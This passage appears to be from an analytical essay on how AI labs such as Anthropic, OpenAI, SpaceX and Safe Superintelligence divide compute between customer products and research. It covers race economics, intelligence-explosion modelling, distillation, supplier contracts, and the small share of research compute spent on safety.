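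METR also found no sign that a shortage of compute for experiments would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this because it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times. The finding may only mean that Anthropic can get the chips it wants. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues for deliberate tests. A lab could run a useful one by giving similar research teams different compute budgets.

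Dwarkesh Patel said in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt* that many researchers were trying to make models reason in 2022, but success came only after labs had much more compute. He asked why it had taken so long if clever work could replace chips. Greenblatt thought that earlier researchers would have gone faster if they could have run each experiment immediately and without bugs. He also said that plentiful compute lets researchers succeed despite poor settings and imperfect code. Chips can therefore partly substitute for skill, and a lab whose AI writes cleaner code would need fewer chips for the same result.

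### Diminishing returns

Even a lab with plenty of labor and compute can run into harder problems. Whitfill and Wu describe this with two more numbers: φ, which is below 1 if each proportional improvement in software is harder to find than the last, and λ, which is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Whitfill and Wu ask under what conditions AI that can fully replace human researchers would make software improve ever faster on a fixed stock of chips.

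| Relation of labor to compute | Condition for ever-faster progress |
|---|---|
| Labor easily replaces compute (σ above 1) | φ + λ > 1 |
| Greenblatt's formula (σ = 1) | φ + 0.55λ > 1 |
| Compute is a bottleneck (σ below 1) | φ > 1 |

The top row matches Forethought's condition for a speed-up, which is that each doubling of research effort must more than double what the software can do. Greenblatt's formula requires more because only the labor grows. Each doubling of total effort would have to make the software more than 3.5 times as capable. The bottom row's condition is implausible because it would mean that even an unchanging human staff could produce an explosion.

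The writer and futurist Naam (2026) makes the most developed skeptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI but estimates that this feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He argues that ideas get harder to find and that labs have needed exponentially more resources just to keep up their pace, so better AI researchers may only prevent a slowdown. He also sees a large gap between scoring well on benchmarks and doing real research.

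In his September 2026 essay, published about six weeks before METR's report, Naam argued in part that progress showed no sign of runaway acceleration. A doubled pace at Anthropic weakens that argument, though a one-time doubling is not runaway acceleration. Davidson adds that a moderate improvement in Anthropic's models produced a large increase in useful research labor, which makes one link in the feedback loop stronger than he had believed. Neither point closes a gap of 5 to 10 times. Naam acknowledges that the data are poor and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

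If Naam is right, research compute still matters, because a feedback loop that can't sustain itself needs outside help, and more chips are the obvious source. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns (2025)* assumes that algorithms improve in proportion to the growth of compute, and uses OpenAI's own projection of how its compute would grow. Under these assumptions, AI that completes month-long software tasks 80 percent of the time arrives about seven years later than it would if past trends simply continued. The forecast predates the speed-up that METR found, so the exact delay is out of date, but it still illustrates how much slower growth in compute could delay progress.

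Diminishing returns limit what a lab can gain by changing its split. Raising the research share from 60 to 70 percent gives a one-time increase in research compute of a sixth. A lab whose total compute triples every year gets the same increase from about seven weeks of ordinary growth. The lab could raise the share by another 10 points only three more times before it had no compute left to serve customers.

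Greenblatt expects the returns to hold up much better than Naam does. On the podcast, he guessed that labs would fully automate AI research around 2030 or 2031 and would then make four or five years' worth of progress in one year. By his formula, a lab with a fixed stock of chips would need 12 to 19 times as much labor to do that, and more if ideas got harder to find during the year. He also compared GPT-3, from 2020, with Mythos, which used more than a thousand times as much training compute. To repeat an advance of that size without more chips, AI researchers would have to make up the whole difference with better algorithms. A lab that could also add chips would need less algorithmic progress.

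### When more chips would bring the transition nearer

The lab in the earlier example moves 2 of its 20 gigawatts to research, which raises its research share from 60 to 70 percent. The table shows how much sooner it would reach the transition after one year of the new split, assuming that all progress comes from research and that ideas do not get harder to find within the year.

| What limits research | Faster progress | Time gained |
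|---|---|---|
| Good ideas, with chips to spare | none | none |
| Ideas and compute, with a fixed amount of labor | 7% | under 4 weeks |
| Compute, with ideas to spare | 17% | about 9 weeks |
| Ideas and compute, with AI researchers running on the same chips | 17% | about 9 weeks |

For a $10 trillion prize, the lab needed to speed up the transition by about six weeks to justify the move. It falls short of that with a fixed amount of labor but reaches it if AI has made labor plentiful. For a $1 trillion prize, it needed a speedup of about 13 months. No row comes close to that, so the lab would have to justify the move by a better chance of winning.

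A compute bottleneck thus makes an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips less likely, but if labs have good ideas that they lack the compute to test, it makes each chip they move to research more valuable. The top row also assumes a bottleneck, but the scarce input is ideas rather than chips.

A lab would largely waste extra research compute if its AI could write code but couldn't tell which experiments were worth running. Greenblatt thinks current systems lack good researchers' intuition about which training approaches will work, although he sees it improving. Until it improves enough, people have to choose among the results, and a lab can run far more experiments than they have time to understand. More chips also do little for research limited by something else, such as expert human data, which Patel suspects is behind much of today's progress.

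A lab's chips could be much more useful for research a year later if its AI learns to choose experiments well. That is another reason to use the chips for products first and move them to research later, provided the lab can make the switch quickly.

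## Do rivals push labs toward research or toward products?

Rivals can push a lab toward research sooner, because a lab that uses its chips for products this year and moves them to research next year risks losing to a rival that does the research first. But rivals can also make research less attractive, by copying the results or by spending so much that the lab's chance of winning no longer justifies the cost.

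### A race with one winner

Suppose several labs compete for a single prize, and each lab's chance of winning equals its share of everything the labs spend on research. Spending includes the sales a lab gives up. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who analysed it in 1980. If a lab spends x, its rivals together spend Y and the prize is V, the lab can expect to gain

V × x/(x + Y) − x

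One more dollar of research raises the lab's expected winnings by V × Y/(x + Y)², so the lab should keep spending until that amount falls to a dollar. If n labs are all alike, Y is (n − 1)x, and each lab spends

x = V × (n − 1)/n²

| Labs | Each spends | All spend together | Each lab's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% of the prize | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 22% | 67% | 11% |
| 5 | 16% | 80% | 4% |
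| 10 | 9% | 90% | 1% |

With more rivals, labs do more research in total but less each. Two labs competing for a $10 trillion prize would each spend $2.5 trillion on research. If both halved their spending, each would save $1.25 trillion and keep the same chance of winning, which is why an agreement to slow down is appealing.

If the prize is worth V and a lab's rivals spend Y, the lab's best response is to spend √(VY) − Y. This amount rises at first as rivals spend more, then falls. For the same $10 trillion prize, a lab should spend $1.6 trillion if its rivals spend $0.4 trillion, and $2.5 trillion if they spend $2.5 trillion. If they spend $6.4 trillion, it should spend only $1.6 trillion, and if they spend $10 trillion, it should spend nothing.

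Real labs spend far less than this. Anthropic's compute cost $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A shortage of money and chips explains some of the difference. Dylan Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that labs forecast spending trillions of dollars a year toward the end of the decade. But labs would also spend less than this if they didn't expect the winner to take everything.

### What second place is worth

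If the losers also get something, labs compete only for the difference between winning and losing. Suppose the winner gets $10 trillion and the runner-up $4 trillion. Two labs would then each spend a quarter of the $6 trillion difference, or $1.5 trillion.

The difference is much smaller if the runner-up soon catches up. At a 10 percent discount rate, a $10 trillion prize is equivalent to an income of $1 trillion a year. If the leader has the market to itself for one year and then splits the income with the runner-up, being first is worth one extra year of income, so each lab would spend about $250 billion on the race. With a six-month lead, each would spend about $125 billion. A price war after the runner-up caught up would make both labs poorer but would not change the value of having been first.

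Some labs stay close to the leaders with far fewer chips. Dylan Patel said in August 2026 that the leading Chinese labs, apart from ByteDance, had at most 100 to 200 megawatts of computing capacity each, yet their models did not seem far behind. He expected Anthropic to have at least 25 to 50 times as much by the end of the year.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute might compete. Such a lab could work out a rival's methods from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several labs built their own within months, some with several times less training compute. But even a follower that knows exactly what to do needs about three months to train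 a model, and the leaders can copy its ideas too.

Training on a rival's outputs, loosely called distillation, probably helps followers more. About 4 billion tokens are enough to transfer much of the ability of R1, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Smaller models absorb less. R1 scored 72 percent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Of the smaller models trained on its outputs, one with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) scored 62 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 34 percent. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes up for a good part, but not all, of a tenfold gap in compute.

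How long followers take to catch up is less certain. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* (Abramovitch, 2026) estimates 6 to 12 months but offers no measurement. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best models by a fairly steady amount. Distilled models may do better on benchmarks than on other work, so followers could be further behind than they look. Tang Jie, who runs Z.ai, has said the gap between US and Chinese AI may be widening.

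A short lead could also become more valuable. A leader can use its better AI for its own research, so it might extend its lead even if its rivals' compute grew just as fast. If Greenblatt is right that automated research could produce four or five years of progress in one year, a six-month lead would amount to at least two years of progress at the old pace. Followers might never catch up, and the race would again have something close to a single winner. A lab that expects this soon has a much stronger reason to race than one that expects followers to keep copying leaders for many more years.

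Followers also reduce what a leader earns from customers. According to Dylan Patel, anyone can rent chips, run an open Chinese model such as Kimi on them and earn more than the chips cost. In the model with two uses of compute, suppose such competition halves a lab's sales but doesn't change the prize. If the prize was worth twice as much as sales before, it is now worth four times as much, and the best share of compute for research rises from 80 to 94 percent when a is 0.5. But a lab that pays for its chips from sales might have to use more of them for products to cover its bills.

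### Keeping the best model in-house

Rivals can't train on the outputs of a model they can't use, so a leading lab has a reason to keep its best model to itself. In July 2026, Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* added a commercial reason. A lab with a long lead can sell access to its model at a high markup. If several labs are roughly tied, access becomes cheap, and a lab earns more from products built on its model. With a narrow lead, which OpenAI and Anthropic had in the newsletter's view, a lab might do best to use its top model only in its own products, so that competitors have to build theirs with older technology.

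The newsletter acknowledged that this would probably destroy the labs' income from selling direct access to their models, just as they were preparing to sell shares. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rejected the idea in an interview that week. He said he wanted to put the technology "in everyone's hands" and called the concentration of power "a terrifying thing".

OpenAI's behavior since then is consistent with what he said, but this is weak evidence. In August, Dylan Patel said OpenAI was holding back a model called Astra, which OpenAI announced in September. Patel attributed such delays mainly to safety concerns and regulation. But he also asked why Anthropic wouldn't keep its best model six months ahead of the one it sold if progress accelerated, partly for the competitive advantage.

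Keeping its best model in-house doesn't always move a lab's compute to research, because a lab that uses the model in its own coding tool is still serving outside users. If only the lab's researchers use the model, product compute becomes less valuable, because customers get an older model that rivals can match. Patel expects revenue per megawatt to stall or fall when labs hold back their best models.

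Abramovitch suggests labs could also make money by using their models in their own businesses, such as financial trading. A trading advantage is worth most to a firm that doesn't share it, because firms that spot the same opportunity compete away the profit. Instead of trading, a lab can charge for exclusive access to a model. Patel said the trading firm Jane Street had an exclusive contract with OpenAI for a very fast version of GPT-5.6.

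But trading alone would not transform a lab's finances. Abramovitch puts the industry's trading revenue at about $200 billion a year. A lab that captured a tenth of that would earn $20 billion a year, less than a third of Anthropic's annualized sales in the third quarter of 2026. In accounts like Anthropic's, chips used for trading would also be hard to distinguish from research compute.

### Labs with nothing to sell

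Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024, avoids choosing between products and research because superintelligence is the only product it plans. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites a report by The Economist that SSI has raised $8 billion. In the same report, The Economist counted 29 new research labs founded over two years. Fewer than 35 percent of them had released a commercial product. The 29 labs had together raised $23 billion, not much more than Anthropic spent on compute in nine months.

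Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that SSI was less outmatched than its funding suggested. He argued that larger labs need much of their compute to serve customers and that much of their staff's work goes into product features. He also thought that a lab with a different idea doesn't need the largest possible scale to show that the idea works.

Sutskever is right that products narrow the gap, but a rough calculation from Anthropic's figures suggests that most of it remains. If SSI spent its entire $8 billion on compute over three years, at $13 million per megawatt a year, it would have about 205 megawatts. Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026 was enough for about 1,380 megawatts, nearly seven times as much. Leaving out product compute reduces Anthropic's lead to a little over four times.

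In the contest model, SSI would have about a 10 percent chance against two labs of Anthropic's size. A 10 percent chance at $10 trillion would be worth $1 trillion, but investors had valued SSI at $32 billion before Nvidia invested another $5 billion. Those investors must expect a much smaller prize or a much smaller chance of winning it.

Labs with products can also raise money more easily. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was more than twice all the money SSI has ever raised. In November, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Names 2 Anthropic Favorites Ahead Of Its IPO*. SSI has the advantage that rivals have no outputs of its models to copy. But if it announced a breakthrough, labs with more compute would know it was possible and could use far more chips to reproduce it.

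### Renting chips to a rival

A lab can also rent its chips to competitors, as SpaceX has done since it took over Musk's lab xAI. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that SpaceX's AI revenue nearly tripled in a quarter to $7.56 billion. That revenue came mainly from renting chips to Anthropic, Google and a smaller lab, Reflection AI, not from xAI's own Grok models, according to *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

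The investment newsletter robonomics estimates in *SpaceX* that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX about $25 million a year per megawatt under their original contract. By accepting that price, SpaceX's leaders implied that one more megawatt for their own research was worth less than that to them. They could still value their existing research highly. SpaceX was training Grok 5 on other chips when it signed the contract in May, according to the prospectus passage that Willison quotes.

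At that point, SpaceX had many spare chips. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) quotes an analyst who said that Grok's users had never filled the Colossus 1 data center. It also cites a report that the company was using only 11 percent of its chips' potential, though some of the shortfall could reflect inefficient use rather than idle chips. If the chips would otherwise have sat idle, SpaceX must have thought that more research on them was worth very little, or it lacked the people and ideas to use them.

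The deals had other attractions. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, points out that SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public, that Musk was fighting OpenAI in court, and that Google owned part of SpaceX. He still thinks the shortage of compute was real. He estimates that the rents would cover the cost of building the data centers in about 18 months, not counting running costs.

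Musk's later comments to his staff are better evidence of how he saw SpaceX's research. In August he temporarily renamed an internal chat group "Sell compute because we can't compete" and insisted that revenue per chip mattered more than benchmark scores, according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*, which draws on The New York Times. He also warned that renting out chips might be more profitable than developing new AI, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026).

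In the contest model, this can be the right decision for a lab that has fallen behind. Suppose two equal leaders have together spent half the prize's value. If a third lab's research is as effective as theirs, its first dollar of spending adds $2 to its expected winnings. If its research is half as effective, that dollar adds only $1, so the lab gains nothing by entering. Against four equal leaders, the lab gains by entering only if its research is more than three-quarters as effective as theirs.

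A lab that is far behind also loses little by helping a rival. Suppose all labs together do 100 units of research. The table shows how a lab's chance of winning changes when it gives up one unit.

| Lab's research | Chance before | If the chips sit idle | If a rival uses them for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 5% | 4.04% | 4% |
| 50 units | 50% | 49.5% | 49% |

Renting chips to a rival reduces the larger lab's chance of winning about twice as much as leaving them idle, while the two choices reduce the smaller lab's chance by almost the same amount.

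SpaceX may also be renting out chips now so that it can do more research later. A year's rent from one megawatt pays for most of the cost of building another, which robonomics puts at about $29 million. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* reports that SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September and expected 2.5 to 3 gigawatts by the end of the year. Musk said he would be surprised if the total was less than 13 gigawatts by the end of 2027. He has called the rental contracts "relatively short term deals", but while they last, a large part of SpaceX's compute is helping Anthropic, a rival. If Anthropic pays $25 million to $40 million per megawatt a year, its $3.1 billion a month at full delivery would rent 0.9 to 1.5 gigawatts.

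Meta, like SpaceX, can afford to build data centers before it has a customer, and then decide whether to use the chips or rent them out. Dylan Patel considers these two companies the only plausible candidates for third place behind Anthropic and OpenAI. So far Meta has mostly kept its compute for itself. In September it started a business selling AI to other companies, but Engadget's *Meta is starting an enterprise business to justify its massive AI spending* noted that it had announced no specific plans to lease out data centers.

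In December, Meta was close to renting about 375 megawatts of Google's chips for five years, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Google晶片版圖再下一城*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Meta's executives were considering whether to rent out any surplus at a higher price. Unless Meta plans to rent the chips out, it must expect each additional megawatt to be worth more than the rent. Meta could use the chips to choose advertisements or serve its new business customers, so the deal would not necessarily show confidence in its research.

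## What keeps compute on products?

Anthropic's leaders expect AI to build better AI, yet serving customers still accounted for up to a third of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026. One reason is that selling products now lets a lab do more research later. Sales pay for some of next year's chips and help the lab borrow money and sell shares to pay for the rest.

Lenders want to know how a lab will pay their interest. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and that its junior debt, which ranks behind its other debts, yields about 8.5 percent. At that rate, interest on $100 billion would be $8.5 billion a year. Anthropic could pay that with an eighth of its sales if they continued at the third-quarter pace. Safe Superintelligence, which sells nothing, has raised less in total than one year of that interest.

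### Ordering chips too early

In February 2026, Dario Amodei had a hunch that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a data center" was only one to two years away. Dwarkesh Patel questioned him about this, since a lab that expects superintelligence soon would seem to need every chip it can order. Amodei answered that he was much less sure how soon such AI would bring in trillions of dollars. It could take one year or two, or conceivably five. A new medicine, for instance, still has to go through trials, approval and manufacturing.

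Anthropic's sales were running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold annually. At that rate, they would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027, but Anthropic would have to order the compute well before then. In Amodei's example, it orders $5 trillion of compute, spread evenly over five years. If sales then came to only $800 billion a year, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. Sales at the end of 2027 would be $250 billion if they grew fivefold a year instead, or $100 billion if the tenfold growth came a year late.

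Amodei would rather lose some sales and research than risk the company, so he ordered less compute than the trend implied. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Mowshowitz agrees that some caution is necessary at such growth rates unless a lab is prepared to bet everything.

Patel objected that a lab could put its geniuses to work on AI research if customers were slow to hire them. Amodei asked whether a lab would gain much more from $1 trillion of compute a year than from $300 billion. Patel said it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion worth. Amodei granted some gain but thought the competitor might go bankrupt first. Patel did not say how the lab would pay for the chips during the research.

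Companies with other profitable businesses can better afford such a mistake. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's plans with those of Amazon, which intended to invest $200 billion in 2026, and Alphabet, which projected up to $185 billion.

Anthropic's sales have so far grown even faster than in Amodei's example. Tenfold yearly growth would have brought them to a pace of about $42 billion by the middle of the third quarter, but the actual pace was $68 billion. Amodei said at a conference that the growth had overwhelmed the company and that he hoped for "some more normal numbers", according to press reports that Parekh quotes. Anthropic then ran short of computing power, so it rented expensive chips from SpaceX. A larger order would have paid off, at least up to that point, but Amodei could not have known this when he had to decide.

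Anthropic has since become much less cautious. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion in mid-2026. Including leases, its total commitments had reached about $895 billion by the end of September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That equals 13 years of sales at the third-quarter pace.

### Contracts with suppliers and customers

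Anthropic cannot easily get out of most of these commitments. Tom's Hardware lists the terms of its largest deals:

| Supplier | Stated amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about $161 billion | five years per lease, starting from 2026 | Only after a default |
| SpaceX | up to $121 billion | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice after early 2027 |
| Google | at least $115 billion | 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
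| Amazon | at least $110 billion | 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | at least $45 billion | 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract or fails to deliver |

The SpaceX deal accounts for about $37 billion of the estimated $103 billion a year that these five deals will cost. If Anthropic dropped that deal, it would still owe $66 billion a year, almost as much as its current yearly sales.

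The contracts don't require Anthropic to use the chips for customers, but it has to pay for them either way, and customers are its main source of income. A lab with long contracts can therefore move chips to research only as long as its remaining sales, cash and borrowing cover the payments.

Anthropic has to keep winning customers every year to pay bills that run into the 2030s, because its customers haven't made similar commitments. Two of them provided nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue without being tied to long-term contracts, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Observer's *Dario Amodei's Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) adds that several models can do most business work equally well, so customers will choose the cheapest.

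### What shareholders can demand

Investors who paid for Anthropic's expected growth would have reason to complain if the company took chips away from customers. Its shares began trading on November 19, and a day later the shares outstanding were worth about $1.2 trillion. The Business Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* put the company's valuation at about 40 times its sales over the past year. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said the growth plan was "largely priced in". According to Observer, Anthropic forecast revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, nearly three times its third-quarter pace.

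At most companies, dissatisfied shareholders can vote out the board. Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic's founders jointly control a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares the company issues. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, elects most of the directors, though the founders and employees together can overrule it. Google and Amazon, both large investors, get shares without ordinary voting rights.

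Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. This gives them some legal protection if they sacrifice sales, but it does not require them to do more research. They could also use the public purpose to justify slowing research down.

Shareholders can still sell their shares, and founder control lets Anthropic's leaders ignore a falling share price only until they need money. To raise another $81 billion, the amount it raised in November, Anthropic would have had to issue about 7 percent more shares at the November 20 price, or about 14 percent more at half that price.

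The first hint of how public investors might react came on November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). They closed up 15.9 percent, WPXI reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

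This tells us little about how investors would react to a shift toward research. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its global indexes. Anthropic had also already disclosed in its prospectus a delay of more than a month. The announcement slowed research but left existing products on sale, though Anthropic was also holding back the general release of some newer models, which could reduce its revenue. Investors have not yet seen Anthropic cut current sales to speed up research.

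### Rationing inside OpenAI and Google

Researchers also have to compete for chips inside their own companies. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. The report, which The Irish Times reprinted as *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, relied on ten current and former employees. Researchers at OpenAI apply to top executives for computing credits. People close to the company said that researchers who didn't work on language models often got none, or too few to test their ideas properly.

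Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on reasoning, left the company in January after seven years. He wanted to work on models that keep learning from new data without forgetting what they learned before. People close to him said OpenAI's leaders had rejected his requests for more compute and staff. A month before Tworek left, Sam Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT after Google released a stronger model.

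Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, disputed the account. He said that long-term, foundational research still took most of the company's compute and investment, and that feedback from models in use speeds up research. Research made up 62 percent of OpenAI's 2025 payments to Microsoft, which partly supports him. But that share would also include work on the next version of ChatGPT's model, so it doesn't show that most of the compute went to long-term research.

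The dispute seems to be largely about which research gets chips. According to people familiar with the dispute, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, turned Tworek down because he disagreed with his scientific approach and thought language models were more promising. A lab racing toward superintelligence might make the same choice, so the Financial Times account is good evidence that competition leads labs to favor research with quick results, but weaker evidence that serving customers takes chips away from research overall.

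Customers compete with researchers more directly at Google, which rents out its own chips, called TPUs. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that some of Google's AI researchers felt they were losing out to paying customers. In the article, which the Los Angeles Times reprinted as *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*, veteran AI researcher Oren Etzioni said that "every TPU has three suitors". Google's cloud business had signed contracts for more than $460 billion of future work, nearly twice as much as a quarter earlier. Researchers competing with such contracts, which set a price and a delivery date, can only guess at the value of an untested idea.

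Google said that it balances customers' needs against long-term research. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that Google DeepMind's needs for building leading models come first. In an example that fits this priority, former Google researcher Andrew Dai said that a large training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about a quarter, and that some people abandoned their work. Those researchers lost their chips to other research.

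Dai said researchers who want more compute now tend to choose short-term questions whose answers could go into the next version of Gemini. He left to found a startup after concluding he could not get enough compute at Google to improve how AI understands images. Anna Goldie left DeepMind to co-found Ricursive Intelligence and got about as much compute outside Google as it had offered her to stay. So some of the research that large labs turn away continues elsewhere, on chips that other investors pay for.

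### When customers leave

A lab that takes chips away from products has to raise prices or limit how much customers can use. PYMNTS's *Amazon Says AI Rate Limits Are For 'Fair Access'* reports that in April 2025, some Amazon customers complained about limits on their use of Anthropic's models and said that error messages had become more frequent over a year and a half. Amazon denied any shortage of capacity. The article does not show that any customers left.

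Lost customers can make a temporary shift to research much more expensive. In the earlier example, a lab moved 2 of its 20 gigawatts to research for a year and lost $107 billion in sales. Suppose it then moves the chips back to products, but only half of the remaining lost business returns each year. At a 10 percent discount rate, the total loss is about $196 billion. With a $10 trillion prize, the shift would have to bring the transition forward by nearly 11 weeks to break even, instead of six, and the largest gain in the earlier estimates was about nine weeks.

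A lab with customers waiting for service has less to fear from losing some, because new customers can replace those who leave. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world's AI chips can produce grows about 3.4-fold a year, while demand may be growing about tenfold. If that continues, Epoch AI expects the best models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller, cheaper ones. However, the demand figures are rough, and better chip supply in late 2026 has made it easier for rivals to take on dissatisfied customers.

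Anthropic's revenue rose fourteenfold while it was turning down demand, which suggests that rationing alone does not drive many customers away. Model quality may matter more. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth partly to unpopular versions of its Opus model and to OpenAI's strong competing model, Astra.

### Products as preparation

Some people think that a lab cannot reach superintelligence without customers. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that models get good at what they practice and that labs lack the material for practicing most kinds of work. Programmers leave behind code, but there is no comparable record of how people negotiate a deal or run a company. The internet mostly contains descriptions of such work and advice about it rather than examples, so Reed argues that learning more from each example would not help.

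Reed also doubts that labs can simulate what is missing. An automated researcher that does not know how to judge a job cannot tell whether a new model has improved at it. Even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one widely used test. In a market, the information a model needs may not exist until people respond to an actual offer. A lab that improved its AI in isolation would end up with high scores on its own tests and poor results elsewhere. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people target it.

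If Reed is right, the model with two uses of compute is wrong, because some product compute also raises the lab's chance of winning the prize. A lab that expected superintelligence soon would then have more reason to serve hospitals and factories.

In Patel's *We are near the end of the exponential*, Amodei says he expects training on simulated tasks to be enough for broad ability. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow set of literary texts, and it did poorly on other kinds of writing. GPT-2 learned from a wide sample of the internet and did much better. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is following the same path, from math contests to code and then to many other tasks. Patel asked why labs build practice tasks for individual office programs if their models will soon learn on the job as people do. Amodei replied that the aim is to cover enough tasks for the skills to carry over to new ones.

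Reed finds this comparison weak and wrote in May 2026 that he had seen no convincing evidence of such broad transfer. Later evidence does not settle the matter, because progress has been easiest to measure on tasks with checkable answers, where both men expect AI to do well.

Labs can also learn from using their own AI. The 30,000 agents on Anthropic's internal platform work on real software and experiments, and the company soon finds out whether the results are useful. That may be all the practice AI needs to automate AI research, but it covers little of medicine, manufacturing or politics. Reed accepts that AI could automate AI research but denies that ability in other fields would quickly follow.

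Even on Reed's view, a lab might need only a small share of its chips for this purpose. A model learns much less from the ten-millionth request to fix a spreadsheet than from the first thousand, so the variety of requests should matter more than the number. The lab would want customers in many industries who agree to share their data, and some of them might pay too little to get chips if the lab were maximizing sales.

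### Letting another company serve the customers

Developing models and running them for customers take different skills, so separate companies could do them. Amazon already sells access to Anthropic's models to tens of thousands of customers. If a megawatt used for products earns $50 million a year and a cloud company keeps $20 million for its chips and profit, the lab gets $30 million without using any of its own compute. It could then use all its chips for research and still have an income.

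Such a lab would still have to choose between products and research. With chips scarce, renting some of the cloud company's capacity for research would mean giving up the license fees those chips had been earning. The lab would also have to trust another company with its model, which is a problem if it wants to keep its best one secret. The arrangement mainly protects research from sudden surges in demand, because the cloud company has to find the extra chips.

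### As the transition gets closer

A lab with savings depends less on sales if the transition is near. If Anthropic dropped the SpaceX contract, its $131 billion of mid-2026 savings and the $81 billion from its share sale would pay for the other four deals in the table for about three years without any sales. Salaries and other contracts would shorten that period considerably. Leaders who were sure the transition was a year away could risk going without sales. If it came two or three years later than they expected, they would face the bankruptcy that Amodei described.

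Investors might also fund research directly if they shared the lab's expectations, though they would want a higher return if they expected a boom. Until then, they will probably keep judging a lab by its sales.

The threat of losing customers should fade faster. In the example where half of the lost business returns each year, almost half of the cost comes after the first year. If the transition arrives within a year and makes today's products obsolete, the lab avoids most of that later cost. Competition for chips inside a company should also ease as AI agents get better at research, because researchers could then show results sooner. Contracts like Google's with its cloud customers would still commit some chips.

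Learning from customers could become more important. If Reed is right, once AI can do a lab's research, a lack of practice in other kinds of work may hold the AI back. The lab would then have good reason to keep serving customers in many fields, even if it no longer needed their money.

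## How much of the research would make the transition safer?

When a lab moves chips from customers to research, most of them go toward making its models more capable. Anthropic reported that safety got about 6 percent of its research compute in one sample week. At that rate, if a lab raised research from 60 to 70 percent of its total compute, 0.6 percentage points of the increase would go to safety research and 9.4 to capability research.

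Ghaffary gives a wider range from the same Anthropic report, 6 to 12 percent depending on the type of research, but describes it as compute for safety monitoring. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If the same percentages applied then, roughly $360 million to $710 million of that went to safety.

### What a lab gains from caution

A lab that slows down for safety gives up part of its lead, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose two equal labs compete for a $10 trillion prize, with a 10 percent chance of a disaster that would destroy the prize and cost everyone else $100 trillion, about a year of world output. If one lab spent three months on safety work and published the results, the risk would fall to 8 percent whoever wins, but that lab's chance of winning would fall from 50 to 45 percent.

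| | No delay | One lab delays | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful lab's expected gain | $4.5 trillion | $4.14 trillion | −$0.36 trillion |
| Rival's expected gain | $4.5 trillion | $5.06 trillion | +$0.56 trillion |
| Everyone else's expected loss | $10 trillion | $8 trillion | +$2 trillion |

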